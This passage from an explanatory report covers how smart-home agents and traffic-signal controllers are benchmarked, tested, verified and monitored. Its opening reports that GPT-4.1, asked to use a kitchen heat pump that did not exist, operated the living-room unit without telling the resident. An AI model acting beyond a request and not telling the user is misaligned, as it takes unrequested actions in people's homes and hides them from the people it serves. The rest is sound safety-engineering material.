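Some impossible requests led to actions that nobody had asked for. When asked to warm the kitchen with a heat pump that didn't exist, GPT-4.1 used the one in the living room instead of telling the resident. It also accepted many impossible schedules, and correctly handled only 12 percent of the contradictory requests that were set for a given time. GPT-5.1, which reasons at length before answering, handled all of them correctly.

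That reasoning takes time. GPT-5.1 took an average of 109 seconds to respond to a possible hint, compared with about 24 for GPT-4.1. A delay of nearly two minutes hardly matters when a room takes half an hour to cool, but it is far too long for turning on a hallway light or responding to smoke.

### SMH-Bench: larger homes and newer models

*SMH-Bench* (2026), a test developed partly at the appliance maker Midea, covers newer models and much larger homes. Its 1,100 tasks are set in homes ranging from small apartments to a house with 31 rooms and 135 devices. They include commands for several devices, vague requests, references to earlier conversations and lasting automations, such as turning on the stair lights when someone moves in certain rooms. An agent fails a task if it changes a device that the task did not involve.

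The 13 models worked in two ways. In one, they received a summary of the whole home and answered directly. In the other, they started with a basic list of rooms and devices and had to look up the rest. The table shows results for the second method, which is closer to how a household agent would work.

| Model | All tasks | Simple commands | Vague requests | Automations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2% | 94.0% | 92.0% | 64.0% |
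| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.1% | 93.3% | 91.3% | 68.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.6% | 94.0% | 84.7% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 56.5% | 69.3% | 72.0% | 21.3% |

Vague requests are no longer the main weakness, at least when the model can inspect the home and ask a question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only 61.3 percent on them when it had to answer directly from the summary. Automations remain difficult with either method. The best score on them was 70.7 percent, from Gemini 3.1 Pro with the summary. GPT-5.4 did better with the summary than with the other method, scoring 65.3 percent.

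An automation is in effect a new trigger-action rule. If a model writes the wrong rule, that rule runs every day and may conflict with the household's existing ones. The scores for automations measure whether the new rule starts under the right conditions and takes the right action. A night-locking rule could pass such a test and still lock the door during a fire.

The paper also reports that models do worse in larger homes. With the summary, Gemini 3.1 Pro reportedly falls from 95.3 percent in simple homes to 83.8 in complex ones, and the smaller Qwen3.5-9B from 73.3 to 46.7. A decline is plausible because larger homes have more devices to confuse, but these numbers are doubtful. Gemini's average across all homes is 83.5, lower than its scores for both simple and complex homes. Both models' scores for simple homes are also identical to their scores for simple commands, so the comparison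 may cover only those commands.

### SmartBench: noticing that something is wrong

In both of these tests, a resident asks for something. *SmartBench* (Zou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether a model notices a problem when nobody has asked for anything. Half of its 4,400 samples are normal and half are abnormal. Some show the state of 62 devices at one moment, and an abnormal one may include a door left unlocked while everyone is out. Others are sequences of 20 to 4,732 events, in which a tap may have been running for hours or the air may be getting drier even though a humidifier is on.

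| Model | Abnormal moments found | Normal moments flagged | Abnormal sequences found | Normal sequences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68.9% | 5.5% | 48.8% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.2% | 29.7% | 79.8% | 59.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.6% | 47.2% | 91.0% | 78.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.0% | 41.8% | 59.0% | 40.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best F1 score on sequences, 67.6 percent, but it also flagged most of the normal sequences as abnormal. The F1 score combines the share of problems found and the share of alarms that were correct. A program that called every sequence abnormal would score 66.7 percent.

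False alarms would be even more of a problem in a real home, where far fewer than half of all moments are abnormal. Suppose a model checks the home once an hour and one check in 1,000 coincides with a real problem. At GPT-5's rates for single moments, it would raise about 1.3 false alarms a day, or around 80 for every correct one. With Gemini 3 Pro, the household would get about seven false alarms a day, and most people would probably switch off the alerts within a week.

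Even a correct alarm may not help much if it names the wrong device. The score for naming devices is the number named correctly divided by the number either named or actually involved. If the heater and air conditioner are in conflict and the model names both plus two lamps, it scores 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. The best average was 0.49 for single moments and 0.37 for sequences. Another language model, used as the judge, rated Gemini 3 Pro's explanations acceptable for 74 percent of a sample of abnormal moments.

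The results are a rough guide to danger in real homes. "Abnormal" includes wasted energy as well as safety hazards. The researchers created the abnormal samples by editing normal ones, and GPT-5 wrote some of the normal samples, which may have made them easier for GPT-5 to recognise. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. In a small follow-up test, adding a few worked examples to the prompt raised the average F1 score to 80.8 percent for single moments and 71.2 percent for sequences.

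### Noticing a danger and responding to it

A smart home can fail to detect a danger, or it can detect the danger and respond badly. In the fire described above, the detector worked and the first response was right, but another rule cancelled that response. The thermostat that turns down the heating on a motionless, injured resident carries out its command correctly but doesn't detect the danger.

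The two kinds of failure compound. If a system noticed 70 percent of dangers and responded correctly to 85 percent of those, it would handle only about 60 percent. Even if every response were correct, it could not handle more than 70 percent. None of the three benchmarks measures the whole sequence from noticing a danger to acting on it. SimuHome and SMH-Bench start with a request, and SmartBench ends with an explanation, without testing whether the model would then close the tap or call for help.

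The right response also depends on how certain the system is. A false alarm about a running tap does little harm if the agent only sends a message, but it may interrupt someone's shower if the agent shuts off the water. For a fire, a separate smoke alarm with its own siren remains the better choice because it can wake people without a language model. A model could be more useful for unusual combinations that no dedicated detector covers, such as the humidifier in increasingly dry air, where even a slow and somewhat unreliable warning helps.

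### When the internet or the supplier fails

Some rules run on the device itself or on a hub in the home. Others run on a supplier's server, so each command has to travel out of the house and back. If the internet connection fails, the server breaks down or the company ends the service, local rules can continue but server-based ones stop, even though every device in the house still works.

Server-based control can connect products from different manufacturers, give access to large language models, and let the supplier fix a fault in thousands of homes at once. Qwen3.5-4B is small enough to run at home without a server, but it failed almost a third of the simple commands in SMH-Bench and more than three quarters of the automations. For now, it would be sensible to keep locks, heating limits and alarms on local rules and use the server for requests that can wait.

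Local control does not protect against every supplier fault. In January 2016, some owners of Nest thermostats woke up in cold houses because a software update had drained the devices' batteries, The New York Times reported. They had to recharge and restart the thermostats by hand. Better internet access would not have helped, because the update had disabled the thermostats themselves. A simple second thermostat, wired separately and set to a few degrees above freezing, would at least have protected the pipes.

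A single lost device can also disrupt the rules that depend on it. Yu and Liu write that when a sensor goes offline, a platform could disable the rules that use it or keep using its last measurement. If the platform keeps using the last measurement, a thermostat whose sensor failed at 17 degrees might heat the room all night. If it disables the rule, the room might not be heated at all.

Suppose the household has set the door to lock at night only if no detector reports smoke, and a fire then destroys the detector. The door stays unlocked whether the platform keeps the detector's last reading, which was smoke, or disables the rules that depend on it. But if the platform disables those rules, a flat battery in the detector would also stop the door from locking every night. The household needs a warning about the battery, or it may not notice the unlocked door until morning.

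### Residents who did not set up the system

A lock or thermostat serves everyone in the house, unlike a phone, which usually has one user. Yet often only one person has the account and knows the rules. A guest who takes out the rubbish at night may be locked out because nobody mentioned the one-minute rule. A child may not have a phone to override it.

Language-model agents can make this harder to see. Each SMH-Bench task includes only one user's instruction and preferences, so the benchmark doesn't test what should happen when two residents want different temperatures. SmartBench gives the model a short household profile, such as a single office worker or a family on holiday. If the profile is out of date, the model could mistake a grandmother who gets up at 3 a.m. for an intruder, or turn off the heating while she is home because the profile lists the family as away.

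The most serious case is a partner who uses the system to control someone. With access to the account, the controlling partner can change the temperature, lock doors and see when they open, even from another city. Because the commands are valid and every device works as designed, a conflict checker or fault detector might not register a problem. An alert about an unlocked door at night might even tell the controlling partner that the other person is trying to leave. The person living with these commands may never have agreed to them, unlike a customer whose utility adjusts the thermostat under a contract.

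Physical controls give some protection because they work without an account. A knob on the inside of the door lets anyone leave, and a wall dial can let anyone turn up the heating. Each adult could also have an account that the other cannot delete, with a record of who sent each command. But either adult can use the record to monitor the other, and resetting the devices may alert the other person or erase evidence of what they did.

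Parents have good reasons to stop a five-year-old from turning on the oven or leaving the house at night, but a partner can misuse the same restrictions against an adult. A supplier can reduce this risk by allowing restrictions on specific dangerous appliances while keeping basic heating, light and a way out available to everyone. A door knob that adults can reach but small children cannot may work better than software that has to identify who is at the door.

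## How can behaviour in unforeseen situations be tested in advance?

Engineers cannot write a test for an event nobody has imagined, but they can disable parts of a simulated street, measure how much traffic a controller can handle, use software to search for conditions in which it fails, and prove that some dangerous states never occur. Most of these methods depend on a model, so the reliability of their results depends on how closely the model matches the real street.

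### How a traffic simulator moves cars

By default, SUMO updates every vehicle's speed and position once per simulated second. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) describes SUMO's three main parts: a car-following model that sets each vehicle's speed, a lane-changing model that moves it sideways, and an intersection model that handles signals and right of way.

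Erdmann and Wagner (2025), in *SUMO's Interpretation of the Krauß Model*, explain the default car-following rule. A driver must always be able to stop behind the car in front:

reaction distance + own braking distance ≤ gap + leader's braking distance

Suppose a stationary car is 10 metres ahead, and the driver behind it reacts in 1 second and brakes at 4.5 metres per second squared. The highest safe speed is 6 metres per second, because the moving car covers 6 metres before it brakes and 4 while braking. SUMO then subtracts a small random amount from this speed to represent imperfect driving.

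This rule is meant to keep simulated cars from crashing, so it suits studies of delay but not of safety. If a controller used a dangerously short yellow light, SUMO would normally show emergency stops instead of collisions. Researchers therefore count near-crashes, for example when a car would hit the one in front within 1.5 seconds if neither changed speed. Erdmann and Wagner note that users can add errors in drivers' perception to make collisions possible, but turning this into a proper safety model takes considerable work.

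Other simulation settings can also hide a failure. *Calibration of Vehicular Traffic Simulation Models by Local Optimization* (2025) describes a model of Brussels in which cars jump from the stop line to the far side of a junction, which saves computing time. Cars that never occupy a junction cannot block it, so a test using this shortcut everywhere could miss gridlock. The simulation therefore switched to a detailed model wherever the road ahead was more than 40 percent full.

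### Matching the simulator to the street

Calibration means adjusting a simulator's settings until its traffic resembles measured traffic. *The Calibration Illusion in Traffic Microsimulation* (Hickert, Samaei and colleagues, 2026) compares calibration methods on a small artificial motorway. With the default settings of the simulator SUMO, simulated speeds were off by about 40 percent on average. The best automatic method reduced the error to about 5 percent, but the match got worse on larger networks. The paper also cites an estimate that collecting data, building a motorway model and calibrating it takes 180 to 4,500 working hours.

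A city junction may be harder still to match in simulation because it has turning traffic and pedestrians. Results also depend on the road layout. *LightSim* (2026) compares five controllers on simulated street networks from six cities. Max pressure ranked first in four of them, but the full rankings had little in common between cities, with an average correlation of 0.12 (1 would mean the same order). A city that relies on a simulation of another city could easily choose the wrong controller.

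### Injecting faults

Once the simulator behaves reasonably, engineers can add faults. They can block a lane by parking a simulated vehicle in it for 20 minutes. They can also simulate a dead detector by replacing its reading with zero before it reaches the controller. The simulated cars keep arriving, but the controller registers an empty lane and may never give it a green light.

Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sim2Signal*, did this with controllers trained by reinforcement learning. They trained them in one simulator and used SUMO to stand in for the real world. Each lane's detector had a fixed chance of failing for the whole simulated hour. These are average travel times at single junctions in Bullhead City, Arizona, and Ingolstadt, Germany:

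| Chance that each detector fails | Bullhead City, trained controller | Bullhead City, max pressure | Ingolstadt, trained controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 168 seconds | 256 seconds | 37 seconds |
| 20% | 168 seconds | 256 seconds | 37 seconds |
| 50% | 2,499 seconds | 972 seconds | 38 seconds |
| 70% | 2,499 seconds | 985 seconds | 158 seconds |

A fixed-time plan, which reads no detectors, averaged 183 seconds in Bullhead City and 54 in Ingolstadt. In Bullhead City, the trained controller was slightly better than the plan until half the detectors were likely to fail. At that point, only 53 vehicles got through in an hour, compared with 1,348 at the lower failure rates. In Ingolstadt, which had much less congestion, the same failure rate made almost no difference.

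The identical results in neighbouring rows suggest that which detectors failed mattered more than how many. Each figure comes from one random draw, so a different set of failures might have caused the collapse much earlier. A thorough test would disable each detector in turn, then each pair.

A 20 percent failure rate is realistic. Al Rafi and colleagues cite a seven-month study of 2,263 motorway detectors in which a quarter reported no data. Even working sensors can cause problems if they cover less of the road than the controller was trained with. When the Bullhead City controller received readings only from the last 100 metres before the stop line, the average travel time was 2,333 seconds.

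Partial failures need their own tests. *Stability-Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneity-Aware Composite Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control* (2026) varies both the share of lanes with faulty detectors and the share of vehicles each faulty detector misses. Within the ranges tested, the share of missed vehicles had a much larger effect. The number of faulty detectors may therefore be a poor predictor of how badly the signals will work.

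Remedies can also fail. Al Rafi and colleagues tried six ways to prepare the controller for bad readings. With half the detectors likely to fail, all six helped in Bullhead City, though none matched the fixed-time plan. At a junction in Tempe, Arizona, the unprepared controller averaged 155 seconds, and the six remedies raised that to between 233 and 485 seconds.

*MDRC* (2026) instead estimates the missing readings. With half of all readings missing, the estimates improved traffic even when the fault detector overlooked 40 percent of the gaps. But the test assumed that the detector never mistook a good reading for a missing one, which is optimistic for a quiet street, where a reading of zero cars is often correct.

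Fault injection tests only the faults that someone thought to include. The benchmark by Al Rafi and colleagues leaves out lane closures, pedestrians and combinations of different kinds of problem, such as faulty sensors together with delayed commands. Home benchmarks have a similar limit. SmartBench, for example, includes only abnormal cases that its researchers thought to create.

### Mapping how much traffic a controller can handle

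Traffic demand can also exceed what anyone planned for. Kwesiga and colleagues tested their controller on a few unfamiliar traffic patterns. *Systematic Analyses of Reinforcement Learning Controllers in Signalized Urban Corridors* (Song, Eder and colleagues, 2026) instead maps a range of demand at three simulated junctions along one road, with north-south traffic on one axis and east-west traffic on the other.

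1. Choose a point on the map, such as 600 vehicles an hour north-south and 800 east-west.
2. Simulate random arrivals at those rates. Vehicles that cannot enter because the road is full wait in a backup queue outside the network.
3. Check whether the backup queues stay limited or keep growing.
4. Mark the point as stable or unstable and repeat the test at the next one.

The stable points form the controller's capacity region. Its edge is hard to locate exactly. If 800 vehicles arrive in an hour and 790 get through, the queue grows by only ten, which random variation can easily hide. Runs near the edge therefore have to be long.

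Outside the region, average travel time means little because it depends on how long the simulation runs. Both the queue and the average wait are longer after two hours than after one. The 2,499 seconds in Bullhead City clearly show a breakdown, but the exact number depends as much on the test's one-hour length as on the controller.

Roads also limit how much traffic an intersection can serve, whatever the controller. Suppose each approach has a saturation flow of 1,800 vehicles an hour. If demand is 900 vehicles an hour in each direction on both streets, each street needs green half the time, which leaves no time for yellow. *Position weighted backpressure intersection control for urban networks* (2018) states that no control method can serve demand outside the network's capacity region. A better controller can help if demand is above the current controller's limit but below the road's. If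 demand is above the road's limit, the city has to reduce traffic or add capacity.

Song and colleagues trained three versions of a learned controller at 700 vehicles an hour in each direction, close to the limit of what max pressure can handle. All three stayed stable over a substantially larger range of traffic volumes than max pressure did. This is consistent with Varaiya's proof about max pressure, because the simulated road does not meet the proof's assumptions about queue space and travel time.

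A map like this shows how much spare capacity a controller has on an ordinary day, and engineers can redraw it to include a fault. If a crash halves the saturation flow on the east-west road, 700 vehicles an hour there need green 78 percent of the time, while the same number north-south need it 39 percent of the time. The total is 117 percent, so no controller can prevent the queues from growing.

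The study's network is very simple, with one lane in each direction and no turning traffic. Demand also stays constant during each run, whereas a crowd leaves a stadium in a surge. A brief surge outside the region may be harmless if the queue fits on the road and clears afterwards.

### Searching for conditions that cause failure

Testing every combination of conditions soon becomes impractical. Five conditions with 20 possible values each give 3.2 million combinations. At one minute per simulation, running them all on one computer would take about six years.

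A search algorithm uses the result of each simulation to choose the next one. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) describes a version called falsification, in which a score measures how far the system is from breaking a requirement. If the requirement for a junction is that nobody waits longer than 180 seconds, the score is 180 minus the longest wait, and a negative score means failure.

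| Simulated conditions | Longest wait | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One dead detector | 90 seconds | 90 |
| One blocked lane | 110 seconds | 70 |
| Both | 165 seconds | 15 |
| Both, with the detector failing ten minutes earlier | 210 seconds | −30 |

In this invented example, the algorithm keeps the blocked lane because it lowered the score, combines it with the other fault, and then varies the timing. An engineer might never have tried that timing. Pei and colleagues used a related idea when they trained a program to generate difficult traffic for their nine junctions.

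The algorithm may also find failures in situations that could hardly happen, such as a thousand pedestrians at one crossing at 4 a.m. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) calls the balance between critical and plausible scenarios the central challenge of such methods. Engineers can limit each condition, but limits that are too tight exclude the unusual events the search is supposed to find.

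A poorly chosen score can also hide failures. Al Rafi and colleagues first measured unfairness by how much the number of vehicles served differed between the approaches to a junction. In total gridlock, no approach is served, so the difference is close to zero and the junction appears fair. They fixed this by adding waiting time to the measure. A search using the original score would have counted gridlock as a success.

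If the search finds a failure, engineers have a specific case to fix. If it finds none, there may still be one in a part of the range it never tried.

### Proving that two greens never conflict

Model checking can examine every case if the model is small enough. Yu and Liu used it to find conflicts between household rules. For a traffic signal, the engineer describes each state and the allowed transitions between them, and the software follows every possible path.

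Take a signal with two phases, north-south and east-west. Each can be green, yellow or red, which gives nine colour combinations. The controller is supposed to go through these states in order and then return to the first:

| State | North-south | East-west | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Green | Red | 2 |
| 2 | Yellow | Red | 3 |
| 3 | Red | Red | 4 |
| 4 | Red | Green | 5 |
| 5 | Red | Yellow | 6 |
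| 6 | Red | Red | 1 |

States 3 and 6 look the same to drivers, but the controller has to store which street gets green next. Starting from state 1, the software reaches only these six states. None has two greens, so the requirement "never two conflicting greens" holds in this model.

Now suppose a programmer adds a rule for ambulances: "If an ambulance approaches from the east, turn east-west green." The software tries the new transition from every state. From state 1, it leads to green in both directions, and the software reports the path:

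north-south green, east-west red → ambulance request → both green

This path is called a counterexample, and it shows the programmer what to fix. If the programmer changes the rule to apply only when north-south is not green, the model passes the check, but an ambulance request in state 2 turns east-west green while north-south is still yellow. A stricter requirement that each street must have red whenever the other has green or yellow would catch this.

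A signal that stays red forever meets even the stricter requirement, so engineers also check that each street eventually gets a green light. *Extending the Real-Time Maude Semantics of Ptolemy to Hierarchical DE Models* (2010) checked both kinds of requirement for a pedestrian crossing. Writing requirements precisely can be useful in itself. *Specification and Verification of Distributed Embedded Systems* (2010) found that informal requirements for junction controllers were inconsistent with one another.

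The number of states grows quickly. Ten independent junctions with six states each have about 60 million combinations, even without timers or detectors in the model.

### Why the proof covers only the model

A crossed wire in the cabinet could turn on the wrong light even if the model is perfect. The installed software may also differ from the model, or a city may change the software after the check.

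*Model Checking as Program Verification by Abstract Interpretation (Extended Version)* (2025) includes a small example in which cars can stop or drive at a traffic light. The software proves that no car ever drives while the light is red. This is true in the example because the model contains no transition for running a red light, which drivers at real junctions sometimes do.

Neural controllers are harder to test because their behaviour depends on numbers rather than a short list of states. With ten lanes and 0 to 20 cars in each, there are about 17 trillion possible inputs. Checking a million a second would take more than six months and would cover only one decision, not the traffic that follows.

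Verification tools therefore calculate limits on the network's output for a whole range of inputs at once. The limits are deliberately too wide, so the tool cannot miss a bad output, but it may warn about outputs the network would never produce. *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (2024) uses such tools during training and argues that several earlier methods of safe learning give no practical formal guarantee for neural controllers.

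The proof also has to match the actual network. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) uses a rule that researchers had proved for a car that can choose any acceleration within a range. Their trained network could only brake, coast or accelerate, so they had to extend the model before they could apply the proof.

At a junction, it is often easier to check only the shield, the separate software that limits the network's choices, than to include the network in the proof. The next section explains how a shield works.

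### How long is long enough without a failure?

Suppose a controller has passed all these tests and then runs on real streets without a failure. If each hour at each junction has the same small chance *p* of a failure, independent of the others, the chance of no failures in *n* hours is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The probability of seeing no failures in *n* tests falls to 5 percent when the true failure rate *p* is about 3/*n*. At any higher rate, a run without failures would be less than 5 percent likely. So 3/*n* is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate, which statisticians call the rule of three.

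To show that a controller fails less than once per 100,000 junction-hours, a city needs about 300,000 junction-hours without a failure. A trial at 100 junctions would take 125 days to reach that total. If one failure occurs during the trial, the requirement rises to about 474,000 junction-hours.

Even that standard of one failure per 100,000 junction-hours would mean a failure every four or five days in a city with 900 signals. To show that the whole city would have less than one failure a year, a trial at 100 junctions would have to run for 27 years without a failure. Street trials can therefore rule out frequent failures, but hardly the rare and serious ones.

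Simulation provides more hours of testing. The Brussels model needed at most 11 minutes to simulate a day, so 125 days would take less than 24 hours of computing. But those hours don't test how the system handles faults that the simulation leaves out.

The calculation also assumes that failures are independent, but a city-wide power cut would darken all 100 junctions together. For that kind of event, 3,000 hours at 100 junctions count as 3,000 hours, not 300,000. The upper bound is then one failure per 1,000 hours, or one every six weeks. A trial with no power cut would not show how the system behaves during one.

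A faulty update can also affect every junction if they all run the same software. So can snow, which a trial from April to August does not include. Engineers have to test such events separately, for example by deliberately disconnecting the power or the network at a quiet time.

### Running alongside the old controller

Before a new traffic light controller goes into operation, engineers can run it alongside the old one. The new controller receives the live detector readings and computes commands, but the old one still operates the lights. Engineers then compare the two sets of commands.

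A trial that records the new controller's decisions without carrying them out shows whether the software crashes, answers too late or requests something forbidden. If a real emergency occurs during the trial, such as a burst water main, engineers can see what the controller would have done without exposing anyone to the result.

Parallel running cannot show how much delay the new controller would cause. Suppose the new controller would have ended a green light after 20 seconds, but the old one kept it on for 40. The detectors then register traffic shaped by the old controller's choice. Ending the green earlier might have created a queue, but the new controller never has to deal with it in the test. Engineers can copy the traffic at the moment of disagreement into a simulator and continue from there, but the result then depends again on the simulator's calibration.

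### Introducing a controller in stages

A closed test site is one step between simulation and public streets. US DOT's *An Advanced Traffic Control Model for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) reports on a system that researchers tested first in simulation and then at the Mcity test site in Ann Arbor, Michigan. The system reduced delay for vehicles and pedestrians by up to 35 percent. A test site lets researchers stage rare events safely, but it lacks real rush-hour traffic.

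On public streets, a city can start with one junction at quiet times, with an engineer ready to switch back to the old plan. It should decide beforehand which results would stop the trial. Otherwise, it is tempting to explain away each problem as it comes up. The rule of three shows how little the early stages can prove:

| Trial with no failures | Junction-hours | Upper bound on the failure rate |
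|---|---|---|
| 1 junction for 4 weeks | 672 | 1 in 224 hours |
| 10 junctions for 8 weeks | 13,440 | 1 in 4,480 hours |
| 100 junctions for 125 days | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 hours |

Releasing changes in small stages still limits the harm. If Nest had sent its faulty thermostat update to a few hundred homes first, and the trial had lasted long enough for the batteries to run down, it might have noticed the problem before more households lost their heating.

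Some failures appear only at full scale, like the backlog of requests from Waymo's cars in San Francisco. Similarly, testing one new traffic signal cannot show what happens when queues from several new signals meet. Each larger stage therefore needs its own drills, with as many devices failing at once as a real emergency could affect.

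## What can catch a bad decision while the system is running?

Some faults get through every test, and others appear only after installation, such as when a relay sticks or a detector fails. A runtime monitor is an independent component that watches a working controller and intervenes when the system breaks a stated condition. The simplest kind checks the lights at a junction against a table of which lights may show together. Others predict what a command could lead to, or check whether the latest readings still resemble the data used to design the controller. All of these monitors need a safer fallback to switch to when they intervene.

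### The conflict monitor

US manufacturers also call the conflict monitor in a signal cabinet a malfunction management unit. Besides conflicting greens, it responds to faulty signals and operating voltages, according to Econolite's *MMU2-16E Datasheet* (2019). In City of Mesa's *Specification for Traffic Signal Cabinet Assemblies* (2019), it works with eight load switches, which turn the lamps on and off at the controller's command, and four relays, which can connect the lamps to a flasher instead.

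At the four-way junction described earlier, the eight vehicle phases form 28 pairs, and only eight of those pairs may have a green light at the same time. The monitor stores the allowed pairs in a table. In some cabinets the table is a physical part, such as the diode card covered in Oregon DOT's manual.

Suppose a load switch fails and keeps the westbound green (phase 4) lit while southbound traffic (phase 2) also has green.

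1. The monitor measures the voltage on the wires to the lamps and registers a green for both phases.
2. It looks up the pair in its table, where 2 and 4 conflict.
3. If the conflict lasts more than a fraction of a second, the monitor releases the relays, which disconnect the lamps from the load switches and connect them to the flasher.
4. Every approach flashes red until a technician repairs the fault and resets the monitor.

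The controller may have commanded a red for phase 4 all along, so model checking would not have found this fault. The monitor catches it because it measures the wires themselves.

However, the monitor measures the signals inside the cabinet, so if an installer swaps two cables in the street, it registers a permitted pair while drivers face conflicting greens.

The monitor also does not check whether the timing makes sense, so a learned controller could bring a whole district to a standstill without triggering any conflict monitor. If the main road stays green for an hour while the side street waits, the lights show a permitted pair the whole time. They also show only permitted pairs during a yellow trap.

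A failed monitor is easy to overlook because the signals work normally without it. Reno A&E's *MMU-1600G Series Operation Manual* (2015) recommends testing each unit at least once a year. With yearly tests, a unit that fails at a random time leaves its junction unprotected for six months on average.

### Shields

A conflict monitor responds only after the wrong lights are on, and its one response stops normal operation. A shield is a runtime monitor that replaces a forbidden command with a permitted one before it takes effect. Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015), in *Shield Synthesis*, illustrated the idea with a crossing between a highway and a farm road, where the shield enforces three rules:

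- The two roads never have green together.
- Both roads have red when an emergency vehicle approaches.
- Green never passes from one road to the other without a moment of red for both.

The shield compares each command with these rules and with the lights before it:

| Current lights | Emergency vehicle | Controller's command | Shield's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway green | No | Highway green | Highway green |
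| Highway green | No | Farm road green | Both red |
| Farm road green | No | Both green | Farm road green, or both red |
| Farm road green | Yes | Farm road green | Both red |

Bloem and colleagues require the shield to change a command only when necessary and as little as possible, because a shield that always showed red to both roads would obey all three rules but stop all traffic. When a violation becomes unavoidable, the shield may depart from the controller's commands for a fixed number of steps. If a second violation occurs during those steps, the shield enters a mode that still enforces the rules but no longer minimizes its changes.

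Other rules require the shield to look further ahead and replace any command that could lead to a forbidden state. Suppose a city limits pedestrian waits to 120 seconds. The controller decides every 10 seconds, and changing the phase takes 5 seconds.

| Pedestrian's wait so far | Controller's command | If the phase changes at the next decision | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | Keep the main road green | Total wait of 115 seconds | Allows it |
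| 110 seconds | Keep the main road green | Total wait of 125 seconds | Changes the phase now |

The second command does not break any limit while it runs, because the wait only reaches 120 seconds. But once it ends, the controller cannot keep the wait within the limit, whatever it does.

*Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) describes this kind of problem as a game in which the controller picks an action and the environment picks one of its possible results. The winning region is the set of states from which some strategy meets the requirement whatever the environment does. The shield permits only actions that keep the system in that region. At the junction, an ambulance might hold the main road's green for 30 seconds, so the shield has to change the phase when the pedestrian has waited 80 seconds instead of 110. If any number of ambulances could follow one another, no shield could guarantee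 the limit on the pedestrian's wait.

Action masking, which the eight-phase controller used, filters commands in a similar way but does so before the controller chooses.

### Shields for learned controllers

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) applied shielding to reinforcement learning. The shield does not depend on how the learning works, so engineers can verify it separately. In the experiments, shielded controllers performed at least as well as unshielded ones. The main drawback is that someone has to supply an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when.

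In 2019, researchers tested shields on traffic-light controllers trained by reinforcement learning in the traffic simulator SUMO. These shields also corrected commands that were legal but unhelpful. Each shield used a simplified count of the cars waiting in four directions. It was penalized for unequal queues and for changing commands, and the researchers could adjust the balance between the two penalties. For most settings, the shield intervened well under 10 percent of the time. When the penalty for changing commands was too low, it intervened more often and traffic got worse, because the shield was cruder than the controller it overruled.

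One controller in these tests ran well for about half the simulation and then left the main road on red. A conflict monitor would not have reacted, because a red light doesn't conflict with any other signal. The shield got traffic moving again by changing only 20 commands. The shield was the best choice for the simplified model of the junction, but the researchers could not guarantee how it would perform on the simulated roads, let alone on real ones.

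*Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (2020) uses a similar arrangement, in which a local shield can override a city-wide controller at a single junction. In its example, traffic from one direction is unusually dense, and a local correction may even reduce the total waiting time that the city-wide controller is supposed to minimise.

Much of the later work deals with the need for a model of the system. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives strict safety guarantees during and after training, but only if engineers already know how likely each action is to lead to danger. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) presents a method that instead learns the system's behaviour from data and keeps a backup action ready. The paper reports no safety violations in its experiments, but the method guarantees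 safety only with high probability.

A shield built from data could also be wrong. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) therefore uses one dataset to propose a larger safe region and a separate one to certify it. If certification fails, the old shield stays in place.

In *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, Tomashevskiy (2026) points out that a limit on the long-run number of unsafe events does not prevent any particular one. If the limit is ten near-crashes in 1,000 decisions, a controller could use up all ten in the first minutes of a storm. His shield turns the remaining allowance into a limit on each action and adjusts its safety margins when traffic becomes denser or conditions change.

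All these shields depend on their inputs. If the pedestrian's push button is broken, the 120-second count never starts, so the shield has nothing to enforce.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Traffic engineers have long used simple checks for broken sensors. The specification *Traffic Signal Equipment* requires the master unit to check whether each system detector is reporting no vehicles, constant occupancy or erratic readings. The unit disconnects any detector that fails. If too little data remains to choose a timing pattern, it switches to plans based on the time of day.

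These checks miss situations in which every detector works and only the overall pattern is strange, as in an evacuation. A statistical detector can compare the traffic with a forecast. Suppose the forecast is 40 cars in the next quarter of an hour, with a typical error of 5. If 70 cars arrive, the error is six times the typical one. The software then ranks this score against scores from normal periods:

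*p* = (1 + number of past scores at least as high) ÷ (1 + number of past scores)

If there are 99 past scores and none is as high as the new one, *p* is 1 ÷ 100, or 0.01. A small *p* means that such a reading would be rare in normal traffic.

In *Safe Urban Traffic Control via Uncertainty-Aware Conformal Prediction and World-Model Reinforcement Learning*, a preprint from February 2026, Chandra, Navneet and colleagues tested a more elaborate version on records from 10,357 taxis in Beijing. They divided the city into 293 areas. If every area raised an alarm whenever *p* was 0.05 or less, normal traffic would cause about 15 false alarms every quarter of an hour. They used a much stricter threshold, under which an area can raise an alarm alone only if its score is higher than roughly 37,000 past scores.

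The detector found 17 of 23 documented incidents, and 3.8 percent of its alarms were false. That false-alarm rate is low, but the sample is small, and the rate depends on the city's records because anything missing from them counted as normal. The bigger problem is that the median detection came 34.5 minutes after the incident began, which might help with roadworks that last all day but is far too late for a crash.

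### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past forecast errors to put an interval around a new forecast. The interval has a stated coverage, which is the share of cases in which the true value falls inside. Suppose an engineer sorts 99 past errors by size, and the 90th smallest is 12 cars. If the next forecast is 40 cars, the interval runs from 28 to 52.

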